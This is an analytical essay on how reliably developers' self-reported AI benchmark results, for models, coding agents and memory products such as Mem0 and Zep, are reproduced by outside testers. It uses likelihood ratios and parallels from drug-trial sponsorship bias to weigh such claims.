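A developer and an outsider may publish different scores for the same system by chance, because the outsider used a different harness or different settings, or because the developer picked a flattering result. Outside tests have mostly reproduced developers' scores on simple question sets. They have supported claims about agents much less often, and companies' claims about their competitors least often.

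### Scores on fixed questions

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested itself.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
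| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the eight models rank in the same order in both columns. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. For the other seven models, the developers' scores were 1.1 points higher on average, and the developer's score was the higher one for six of them. If there were no bias, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

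The test could easily have missed a modest bias. With Epoch AI's standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a single model's gap had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Because both sides used the same questions, a paired comparison could have detected smaller gaps, but developers rarely publish their models' answers. The result is therefore good evidence against large inflation on GPQA, but it doesn't rule out inflation of a point or two.

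It also covers only one model per developer. Elsewhere, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic claimed 65% on the same questions for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's own 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3. The gap is too big to be chance. Epoch AI attributes it to differences in settings but can't tell which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

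Developers' results held up less well in a larger collection. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a SPAR fellowship project by Sam Donahue, matched 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not clearly differ between American and Chinese developers.

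It's hard to know how much of those 5 points is real. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, language models matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and helped judge whether the two tests had used the same method. An audit of the project found 27 problems, including a bias toward reasoning variants of models. The same page shows a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical of the average, which doesn't fit an average of 5.0. Most gaps may be tiny and a few very large, and the project does describe the distribution as skewed that way. Such a skew would suggest occasional differences in setup more than developers routinely adding 5 points.

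Outsiders also make mistakes, which usually lower the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested several open-weight models through different hosting companies. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and others refused requests because of rate limits. One ignored the reasoning setting for OpenAI's open model, so it performed the same at low, medium and high effort. These problems were worst for newer models, whose scores people most want to check. The developer MiniMax reports that its model's score on one agent benchmark differs by 23 percentage points depending on which programming interface the tester uses.

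### Scores that hold and claims that don't

Testers can rule out such mistakes by first reproducing one of the developer's scores. The US government's CAISI did this for two Chinese models in 2026. In both cases it reproduced the developer's GPQA score but found that the developer's broader claim about how its model compared with American ones did not hold up.

DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro performing as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 91% for Opus 4.6, and was slightly ahead on three sets of competition math problems. It fell behind Opus 4.6 on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, scoring 46% to 63% on a set of abstract puzzles that is not fully public and 44% to 60% on PortBench, which requires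 rewriting a program in another language.

This can happen without any false scores, because a developer can publish accurate results on the benchmarks where its model does well and leave out the rest. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing results, which is an advantage over the developer. But outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, and the US government has its own interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

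Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and that it ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) broadly supports the first claim. The second looks wrong by a wide margin. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on PortBench, compared with 60.7 for Opus 4.8, and 75.3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 87.1. CAISI had to use Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics because GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. Without that prompt, an outside tester might have concluded that Z.ai had inflated its results.

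CAISI warns that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. It ran every model in the same simple agent, so its comparisons between models are reasonable. But its absolute scores are weak evidence of how any of these models would perform in their developers' own coding agents.

### OpenAI's o1 and a different harness

In the best-known discrepancy on an agent benchmark, now an old one, OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The researcher Alejandro Cuadron later measured 30%, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. If Cuadron ran all 500 tasks, the gap is about six standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

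OpenAI tested o1 with Agentless, a harness that takes the model through fixed stages of finding the faulty code, writing a repair and checking it. Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model decide what to do next. Both scores can be accurate, because OpenAI's measures how well o1 repairs code when the work is planned for it, and Cuadron's measures how well it does when it has to plan the work itself.

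Results for other models make this explanation more convincing. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent research (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), collects published scores for the same benchmark. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 38.8% in Agentless and 23.2% in SWE-agent, another harness that leaves the planning to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score changed little between harnesses, with 50.8% in Agentless and 53.0% in OpenHands.

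Put together, these figures show how much the choice of harness affects a comparison between models:

| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | Sonnet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 50.8 | 48.9 | 1.9 |
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 30 | 23 |

Sonnet is ahead in both rows, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from each. The scores come from separate teams and may differ in other settings too.

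Cuadron thought OpenAI should have used OpenHands, then widely considered the best harness available, and suspected that Agentless favors models that have memorized solutions. That's possible, but the scores alone can't show it. It's fairer to criticize OpenAI for promoting o1 as a model that reasons well about new problems and supporting that claim with a test in which the harness did much of the planning.

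Other discrepancies are harder to excuse by the choice of harness. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave developers. Outsiders could not have reproduced those scores with the released model.

### Do vendors get an extra 2 to 4 points?

Guo and colleagues also estimate that model makers' scores on SWE-bench Verified exceed those others get with open-source harnesses by 2 to 4 percentage points, for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. The estimate is based on only two comparisons. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5, and the best open harness reached 77.6%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures are 76.2% and 74.2%.

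The same table holds two more Claude models, and for these the gap almost disappears:

| Model | Maker's score | Best open-source harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7 | 63.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 74.2 | 2.0 |

The four gaps average 1.5 points. Even the largest is not statistically significant by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, because the standard error on 500 tasks is about 1.9 points. For Gemini, "best" means the only open harness listed. The survey also shows a 7-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, but the two scores come from different versions of the model, and Guo and colleagues sensibly leave it out of their estimate.

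They attribute the 2 to 4 points to the makers' harnesses and use of computing power rather than to the models. That may well be right, but nobody compared the makers' harnesses with the open ones under the same settings. The makers could also have used more reasoning effort, or let the model try several times and submitted the best attempt.

Model makers' own agents did surprisingly badly on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among the public entries that Guo and colleagues analyzed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in Claude Code, at 58.0%, and reached 76.4% in another harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in Google's own command-line agent, at 59.4%, and reached 80.2% elsewhere. The developers of the winning harnesses may have tuned them for this leaderboard, whereas Claude Code and Google's agent have to serve ordinary users. So a model maker's agent does not always get the most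 out of its model, and beating that agent on one benchmark is not necessarily a great feat.

### Scores for a competitor's system

These cases all concern developers' published results for their own models. Papers on long-context agents depend just as heavily on the results they publish for other companies' products, which seem less stable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Emily Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. One was the score of competitor Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two other Anthropic scores rose, so not every edit helped OpenAI.

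The most fully documented dispute of this kind is about memory products, which store what a user has said and retrieve the relevant parts to answer later questions. They address much the same problem as Volt's searchable archive of old messages. The products' makers compete on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations averaging about 26,000 tokens each. Each product answers questions about what the two speakers said, and a language model grades the answers against a key.

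In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested their company's product of the same name against several others. The product uses a model to extract facts from each exchange, compare them with similar stored facts, and add, update or delete entries. A second version also stores the facts as a graph of people, places and relationships. The graph version scored 68.44, the plain version 66.88, and Zep, a competing product, 65.99.

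The margins of about 0.2 points printed beside these scores cover only the variation between ten repeated runs. For 1,540 questions, the usual number in LoCoMo tests, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.2 points, and the true figure is larger because all the questions come from ten conversations. Mem0's plain version was therefore not measurably better than Zep, even on its developer's own figures. Both did worse than giving the model the whole conversation, which scored 72.90 but used far more tokens and took about seven times as long as Zep.

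#### Zep's objection

Zep replied that its product had been set up wrongly. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* lists three faults:

- Mem0's testers gave both speakers the role of "user", so Zep treated two people as one person whose identity kept changing.
- They added the time of each message to its text instead of putting it in the field that Zep reads for dates.
- They ran searches one after another instead of in parallel.

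The third fault would affect only speed, but the first two could plausibly lower Zep's score. With its own setup, Zep reports a score of 75.14, nearly 7 points above Mem0's best. Zep took Mem0's scores from Mem0's paper and did not rerun Mem0 itself.

Zep had first announced an even higher figure. According to Atlan's *Zep vs Mem0* (2026), Zep claimed 84%, Mem0 recalculated it as 58.44%, and Zep responded with 75.14%. Mem0 objected that Zep had wrongly included questions from a category that both companies leave out. The arithmetic makes this plausible. The difference between 84% and 58.44% of 1,540 questions is about 394 answers, and LoCoMo has roughly 2,000 questions in all, so about 460 lie outside the 1,540. If Zep had counted its correct answers to those questions but still divided by 1,540, it could easily have gained that much. Zep acknowledges a calculation error in its first version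 but gives no details.

Zep received four scores on the same benchmark, 65.99, 84, 58.44 and 75.14, from two companies that each had a stake in the result. The change of setup and the calculation error each moved Zep's score by far more than the gap between Mem0 and Zep in the original paper.

A later test by Memori Labs, another competitor, offers some support for Zep's complaint about dates. Memori scored Zep at 83.3 on LoCoMo's questions about time, up from 49.3 in Mem0's paper. LangMem, another product, rose from 23.4 to 86.9, while Mem0 rose only from 55.5 to 66.5. Memori may have used a better model, which would raise every product's score, but it's suspicious that Mem0's competitors gained so much more than Mem0 did. In Mem0's paper, the testers also report that Zep answered considerably better several hours after they had loaded the conversations, because it keeps processing them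 in the background. They don't say whether they measured the published score before or after that wait.

#### Letta's file test

Letta, a third company, had a different complaint. Its team created MemGPT, an early memory system that appears in Mem0's results, and couldn't work out how anyone had loaded LoCoMo into it. Letta says in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) that Mem0 never replied to its questions. Mem0 probably didn't run MemGPT at all. Its paper describes MemGPT as one of several systems that others had already benchmarked, and the MemGPT row has no score from the language-model judge.

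Letta then put the conversations in files and gave them to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o mini, the same model Mem0 had used. The agent had to start with a search and could run any number of further searches before answering. It scored 74.0, compared with the 68.5 that Letta quotes for Mem0's best version.

Letta argues that agents work well with files because their training included so many file operations, much as Cao and colleagues argued for Codex. The experiment only weakly supports this, because Letta's software automatically indexes each file so that the agent can search by meaning, which is a good part of what a memory product does. Letta also didn't rerun Mem0. And the score of 74.0 is only about a point higher than the score for reading the whole conversation, so LoCoMo may be too short to distinguish a good memory system from none at all.

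### The same dispute in 2026

By 2026 the scores had risen by 20 points or more, and the companies still disagreed. These are the LoCoMo scores that different companies have published for the two products:

| Publisher | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 paper | 68.4 | 66.0 |
| Zep, 2025 reply | 68.4 | 75.1 |
| Memori Labs | 62.5 | 79.1 |
| Adler and Zehavi, 2026 | 61.4 | about 71 |
| Mem0, 2026 comparison | 91.6 | 80.3 |
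| Zep, 2026 product page | 91.6 | 94.7 |

In all four rows that come from Mem0 or Zep, the publisher's own product won. The two other publishers, who also have products to promote, both put Zep ahead of Mem0, and Memori put itself ahead of both. *Storage Is Not Memory* (Adler and Zehavi, 2026) reports 93.0 for its own system and 94.5 for a competitor. Developers in this field rarely report a higher score for a competitor, so this counts in the paper's favor.

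Scores from different rows can't be compared. Memori also tested the method with no memory product, in which the model reads the whole conversation. It scored 87.5, compared with 72.9 in Mem0's paper. Since this method uses no memory product, the rise of nearly 15 points must come from the answering model, its instructions or the judge. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) likewise attributes disagreements between scores mainly to the answering model, the judge and any reordering of search results. The same page lists Zep's claimed 94.7% above Mem0's own 92.5%.

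Several apparently independent figures are probably copies. Mem0's leaderboard cites "third-party tests" by ByteRover, another developer, that put Zep at 75.1% and Mem0 at 66.9%. After rounding, these match the scores Zep and Mem0 each reported for themselves in 2025. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* says both products ran with the same prompts and judge, but it gives Mem0 91.6% accuracy and an average of 6,956 tokens, both identical to figures Mem0 had already published, which a rerun would be unlikely to reproduce exactly.

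Developers also keep citing old scores when those scores favor them. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with longer conversations, Mem0 compares its April 2026 score of 93.4 with 71.2 for Zep, a lead of 22 points. Zep scored 71.2 using GPT-4o, a much older model. It now reports 90.2, which would cut the lead to about 3 points.

Attempts to reproduce the newer scores have not gone well. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, from another competing project, reports that Mem0's public code does not reproduce its 91.6% score. Hebb Mind used a different model as judge, so its result casts doubt on Mem0's score but does not refute it.

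The benchmark has too many errors to support such fine distinctions. Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, found that 99 of the 1,540 answers in the key are wrong. One wrong answer names a particular Ferrari, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption says it is a red sports car. A perfect system marked strictly against this key would score about 93.6%, yet Zep claims 94.7% and two other makers claim 96.1%.

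A lenient judge model could explain the developers' high scores. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question, and the usual judge model accepted 63% of them. It caught most wrong names and dates but accepted vague answers. A memory system could therefore score quite well by finding the right conversation, even if it retrieved nothing specific from it.

Zep has since had a similar argument with Writer, an AI company whose researchers reported that memory products make models much more likely to flatter users. Zep again objected to the setup, saying the researchers replaced the live conversation with retrieved memories, which no maker recommends, and told the model to answer only from those memories.

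### How often the ranking survives

Rankings have held up best on tests where everyone uses the same fixed questions. All eight models in Epoch AI's comparison kept their places, although the top three scored so closely that this was partly luck. On agent benchmarks, the order can stay the same while the gap between scores changes completely, as it did for o1 and Sonnet. Claims to have matched a named competitor held up less well, and CAISI rejected both of the ones it examined. Mem0 reported a lead over Zep but scored below it in all four of the listed comparisons that other makers published, though two of those were Zep's own.

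The sizes of the gaps follow the same pattern. They were under 3 points for the eight models on GPQA, 19 points for o1 in another harness, and 9 points for Zep once Zep had set up its own product. The setup is the obvious explanation for most of these gaps. None of these cases shows that a developer invented a score, but a score from a wrong setup misleads a buyer just as much as an invented one.

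These cases can't show how often developers' results fail to hold up, because nobody chose them at random. A test that contradicts a famous company's score attracts attention, while one that confirms it may never be published. Epoch AI tested each developer's best model on a single benchmark, and the memory disputes involve a handful of small companies using one flawed answer key.

Outsiders have published almost no checks of developers' results for coding agents on long-context tasks. The one reproduction of recursive language models used other models and much shorter texts, and no outsider seems to have published a rerun of Volt. The closest parallel is memory products, where a small developer also installs a competitor's product, runs it on a benchmark of long texts and reports a narrow win.

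## How much weight should a developer's own comparison get?

When a small company reports that its agent beat Claude Code, few readers will rerun the test, so they have to decide how much to believe the result. Ignoring such reports would discard most of the evidence on long-context agents, because hardly anyone else has tested them. It is more useful to ask how likely the company would have been to publish the same report if its agent were no better than Claude Code.

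### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this question as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(report | the system is better) / P(report | the system is not better)

The vertical bar means "given that". To take account of the report, a reader multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after reading = odds before × LR

For a reader who starts at even odds, a report with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 means the report was equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it should not change the reader's odds.

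A developer with a much better system can usually find a test that shows the advantage, so the highest number tends to be high. The lowest number varies more, and bias raises it.

### How an honest developer can get a flattering result

Developers usually test the kind of work they built their system for. Volt's developers, for example, chose a benchmark that closely matches their LLM-Map tool. That is a reasonable first test, but a different benchmark might have favored Claude Code.

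Developers put more work into their own system and may misunderstand the competitor's settings, as Zep says Mem0 did. They look for a bug when their own agent scores strangely low, but may not when the competitor scores low, because they expected it to.

The decision to stop testing can also favor the developer. Suppose a developer compares two equally good agents on up to 400 questions, checks for a significant difference after every 80, and stops as soon as one appears. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one across all five checks is about 14%. Long-context runs are expensive, so stopping early may seem like a reasonable way to save money.

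Unpublished losses distort the published results even if every team runs a fair test. Suppose twenty teams each build an agent exactly as good as Claude Code and test it once. There is about a 40% chance that at least one team gets a statistically significant win by luck, and that team is the most likely to write a paper.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Researchers can rarely count the results that developers did not publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing so for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one AI model will beat the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the votes, and one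 with a 10-point lead about 51%.

Singh and colleagues sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4. They also found 10 from Google but none from academic labs. A company that tests many variants in private can release whichever scores highest.

This raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. If their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best of two scores will average 0.56σ above the true score, the best of ten 1.54σ, and the best of fifty 2.25σ.

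The two sides disagree about how many points this adds. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. These figures imply a σ of roughly 65, 27 and 5. LMArena objects that the researchers chose their spread arbitrarily, and its own figure is close to what luck would produce in 3,000 votes. Larger gains would require real differences between the variants.

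Singh and colleagues also tested this on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is only noise, but a developer who keeps the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap may be real, in which case releasing the better version is good for users too.

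LMArena's best argument is that voting continues after a model's release, so the effect of early luck fades. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived. In an earlier, weaker reply quoted by Willison, the operators said that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison complains that this doesn't address the paper's point. If the company releases its top scorer, the published score is still the highest of many.

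Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and they disclose that the study began when they suspected the Arena was showing one of those models too rarely.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also measured how much a developer can gain by tuning for a test. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but barely improved its performance on other tasks. LMArena objects that this result is weak evidence about the Arena, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as judge. For coding agents, though, a fixed public benchmark like ArenaHard is a closer parallel than the Arena is.

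Selecting the best result may distort papers on coding agents for longer than it distorts vote-based leaderboards, because no new votes arrive after publication to correct the score. In one of the repeated code-repair tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks, which would be about 1.7 on 400. The best of ten 400-task runs would score about 2.6 points above the average. There is no evidence that Volt's developers or the recursive-model team picked their best run, but readers couldn't tell if they had.

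### Head-to-head drug trials

Drug companies have compared their products with competitors' for much longer than AI developers have. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. They hid the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favored. The sponsor's drug was favored in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who paid for them.

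Such an abstract is weak evidence that the sponsor's drug is better. Suppose the sponsor had the better drug in half the trials. The chance of a favorable abstract must then average 90% across sponsors with the better drug and sponsors with the worse one. Even if sponsors with the better drug always got a favorable abstract, those with the worse drug must have got one 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25. If companies mostly ran trials they had good reason to expect to win, and had the better drug in three-quarters of them, the limit rises to about 1.7.

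The trials had flaws that might explain the pattern, and many involved the competitor's dose. Risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and higher doses add side effects without further benefit. Its maker used 2 to 6 mg in some trials, while competitors allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. Reports of other trials omitted whether the competitor's drug had already failed to help the enrolled patients, or put unfavorable results in a brief sentence at the end.

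Heres and colleagues stress that most of these flaws were subtle and that they can't prove any of them changed a result. Two companies can also both be right if one drug controls symptoms better and the other causes less weight gain.

Other reviews agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size:

- *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials of cholesterol-lowering statins. The odds of a significant result for a drug were about 20 times as high when its maker paid, though the 95% interval runs from 4 to 93.
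- Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices of all kinds. Industry-sponsored studies had favorable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often.
- *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) found positive results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of others. Among trials against another active treatment, the rates were 85% and 71%, a difference that could easily be chance.

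The Cochrane review also found that standard checks of study quality didn't explain the bias. Industry trials did as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding, or keeping people in the trial from knowing who got which drug. A developer comparing coding agents could likewise fill in every field of a disclosure form and still set up a competitor's product poorly.

I think these findings carry over to coding agents in direction but not in size. The competitor's dose in a drug trial closely parallels the competitor's version, prompt and context settings. However, a program scores OOLONG answers by the same rule whichever agent produced them, which removes some of the opportunity for bias. This matters because *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* excluded unblinded trials on the grounds that they favored the sponsor. But developers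 still decide which failed runs to repeat and which tasks to exclude, and they usually know which agent each decision helps.

Outsiders can also repeat a coding-agent test far more cheaply than a drug trial, but these tests lack the public registers and regulators that drug trials have.

### What developers do well

Company-funded drug trials often used better methods than independent ones, with careful randomization, regular audits and detailed knowledge of the drug. The nine independent trials that Heres and colleagues found had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and some were too small to detect a real difference.

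Developers of coding agents have some of the same advantages. They know how to run their own system, while an outsider can easily break it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, changing only the adapter moved one agent's score by more than 50 points. Developers also pay for tests that nobody else would run. Without Voltropy's paper, there would be no published comparison of Volt and Claude Code.

Developers sometimes publish results that hurt them. Ehrlich and Blackman report that Claude Code beat their agent, Volt, at the two shortest text lengths. They also publish the scores from before their exclusions, which show a smaller lead for Volt. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 34.5% on the company's own coding benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5 at 39.5%. Unfavorable results like these deserve a lot of weight, because a developer has little reason to publish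 a loss that didn't happen.

University researchers who invent a method also need it to win, since a paper about a method that loses to Claude Code is hard to publish. They may also have less money than a company for repeated runs. An outside tester with no product has less reason to favor either system, but can still misconfigure one of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a new agent is either 5.6 points better than Claude Code or exactly as good, and a fair test has a standard error of 2 points. The developer reports a win if the measured lead is statistically significant, which requires about 3.9 points. The test produces such a lead 80% of the time if the agent is better and 2.5% of the time if it isn't, so a reported win is 0.80 / 0.025 = 32 times as likely if the agent is better.

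**Selective publication.** Now suppose the developer tries five benchmarks and publishes only the best result. An agent that is no better gets at least one win with probability 1 − 0.975⁵ = 0.119, while a better agent is almost certain to get one. The ratio falls to 8.4 because the developer had five chances to win. With only one test, it would still be 32, even if the developer had planned not to publish a loss.

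**A badly configured competitor.** Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the developer's setup costs Claude Code 4 points on every benchmark. With that handicap, an equally good agent wins any one test 52% of the time and at least one of five 97% of the time. The overall chance of a false win is

0.7 × 0.119 + 0.3 × 0.973 ≈ 0.375

and the ratio falls to 2.7.

**Safeguards.** The developer could release both agents' traces. Suppose outsiders would spot the handicap two times in three, and they find no fault. Preregistration, which means publishing the benchmark, settings and analysis before the test, would cut the five chances to one. Finally, if Anthropic agreed to the settings for Claude Code, the risk of a handicap might fall from 30% to 5%. The table adds these changes one at a time:

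| Evidence | Chance if better | Chance if not better | Ratio | Probability of being better, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fair test | 0.80 | 0.025 | 32 | 97% |
| Best of five tests | 1.00 | 0.119 | 8.4 | 89% |
| Possible handicap as well | 1.00 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Traces released, no fault found | 0.80 | 0.181 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Preregistered as a single test | 0.66 | 0.069 | 9.5 | 91% |
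| Competitor agreed to the settings | 0.78 | 0.032 | 24 | 96% |

The inputs are invented, and different ones would give different ratios. But in general, adding questions to the test can't fix a bad setup. With a 30% chance of a handicap that nobody can detect, the ratio can't rise much above 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 however large the test is, because a large test would reliably show the false lead that the handicap creates.

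### Applying the method to Volt

For a measured lead of d points, a convenient formula compares the hypothesis of a true lead of μ points with the hypothesis of no lead:

LR = exp(μ(d − μ/2) / SE²)

The report favors "better" only if the measured lead is more than half of μ. Taking 5 points as a difference that would matter to a user, Volt's results give these ratios before any allowance for bias:

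| Volt's lead over Claude Code | If all questions are independent (SE 2.24) | If questions about the same text are slightly correlated (SE 4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5, after exclusions | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 2.3, all tasks | 0.8 | 0.9 |

How much weight the comparison deserves depends mostly on whether the exclusions were right. If they were, the scores on the remaining tasks are modest to fairly good evidence of a 5-point lead. The scores on all tasks barely distinguish a 5-point lead from no lead.

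The likelihood ratio is lower because Voltropy chose a benchmark that suited Volt and compared Volt with an old version of Claude Code. In Volt's favor, both agents used the same models, and Voltropy released its code. I would put the ratio at about 2 for the claim that Volt was clearly better than that version of Claude Code on this kind of task. Someone who started at even odds would then give the claim a probability of about 67%.

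For the claim that Volt's architecture caused the lead, the ratio should be closer to 1, because Voltropy published no score for unmodified OpenCode.

### Applying it to ZCode

ZCode is a coding agent from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, it works much like those two products and is built around the company's own GLM models. In August 2026, Zhipu advertised that ZCode scored 2.4 points higher than Claude Code when both ran Zhipu's own model. Liu and Han cite this claim as an example of how vendors sell harnesses.

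Using the same model in both systems is a strength because it rules out a better model as the explanation for the 2.4-point difference. But that difference is very small. Liu and Han's 445 code repairs were enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, while detecting one of 2.4 points would take about 2,100 repairs.

The formula also limits how much evidence a lead of this size can provide, because the ratio is highest when the true lead is assumed to equal the measured one. If two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's calculation, a 2.4-point lead in single runs has a ratio of at most 2.5 on 445 tasks and 1.2 on 100. Repeated runs would raise these limits somewhat, while selection or a poor setup for Claude Code would lower them.

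ZCode could plausibly do slightly better than Claude Code with GLM models. Liu and Han cite a finding by Thangarajah and colleagues that models trained on records from one harness can lose up to 29 points in another, so GLM could do worse in Claude Code if Zhipu trained it in ZCode. A gross error in setting up Claude Code also seems less likely, because Zhipu has experience with it. The model card for *GLM-5.3* reports a command-line benchmark run in Claude Code 2.1.207, with the time limit and sampling settings stated.

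But the nearest comparable case shows no advantage. When Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, it solved 21 of 45 hard tasks. It had solved 21 and 23 in Claude Code, 22 in mini-SWE-agent and 19 in OpenCode. DeepSeek's harness also cost slightly more than any of the others. This result gives no reason to expect a gain of 2.4 points, though a single run on 45 tasks can't rule one out.

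I would give the ZCode claim a ratio between 1 and 2. Someone who already uses a GLM model could reasonably choose between the two harnesses on price or convenience.

### Audits, shared leaderboards and licence terms

The easiest remedy adapts a suggestion from Heres and colleagues that a company running a drug trial ask its competitor for the right dose. The developer of a coding agent could send Anthropic the proposed version, prompt and settings before testing Claude Code. If Anthropic didn't reply, the developer could report that in the paper and include the request.

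Several database companies created a more formal system in 1988, when they founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to replace speed claims based on each company's own tests. The TPC defines the benchmarks, and each company tunes and runs its own product, so nobody has to configure a competitor's. An approved auditor checks the result, and the company publishes its configuration and price for others to challenge.

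The TPC audit covers only the results that companies submit. In 2021, Databricks set an audited TPC record, but its claimed lead over Snowflake came from a separate, unaudited test. Snowflake disputed that test and published a much faster time for its own product. If coding agents had a similar council, Anthropic would have little to gain from entering a contest with Volt. Companies might also submit results from settings that ordinary users would never choose.

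Leaderboards can instead run every entry themselves. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard does this on nine benchmarks, and Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent as a common harness for comparing models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues support such tests but point out that any standard harness has design choices that suit some models better than others. Using a standard harness also makes it impossible to measure what a better one could add. A leaderboard for products like Volt would have to use the same model for every entry and let the harness vary.

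Even when a benchmark's operator runs every entry itself, the comparison can be skewed if developers choose which scores appear. This happened on the Arena, where the operator, LMArena, collected all the votes. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena agreed to make its rules clearer but defended its policy of publishing results only for models that the public can use.

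Preregistration has a similar weakness, because a developer can try a public benchmark in private and register the plan afterwards. Someone else could prevent this by generating new tasks after the developer has frozen the system.

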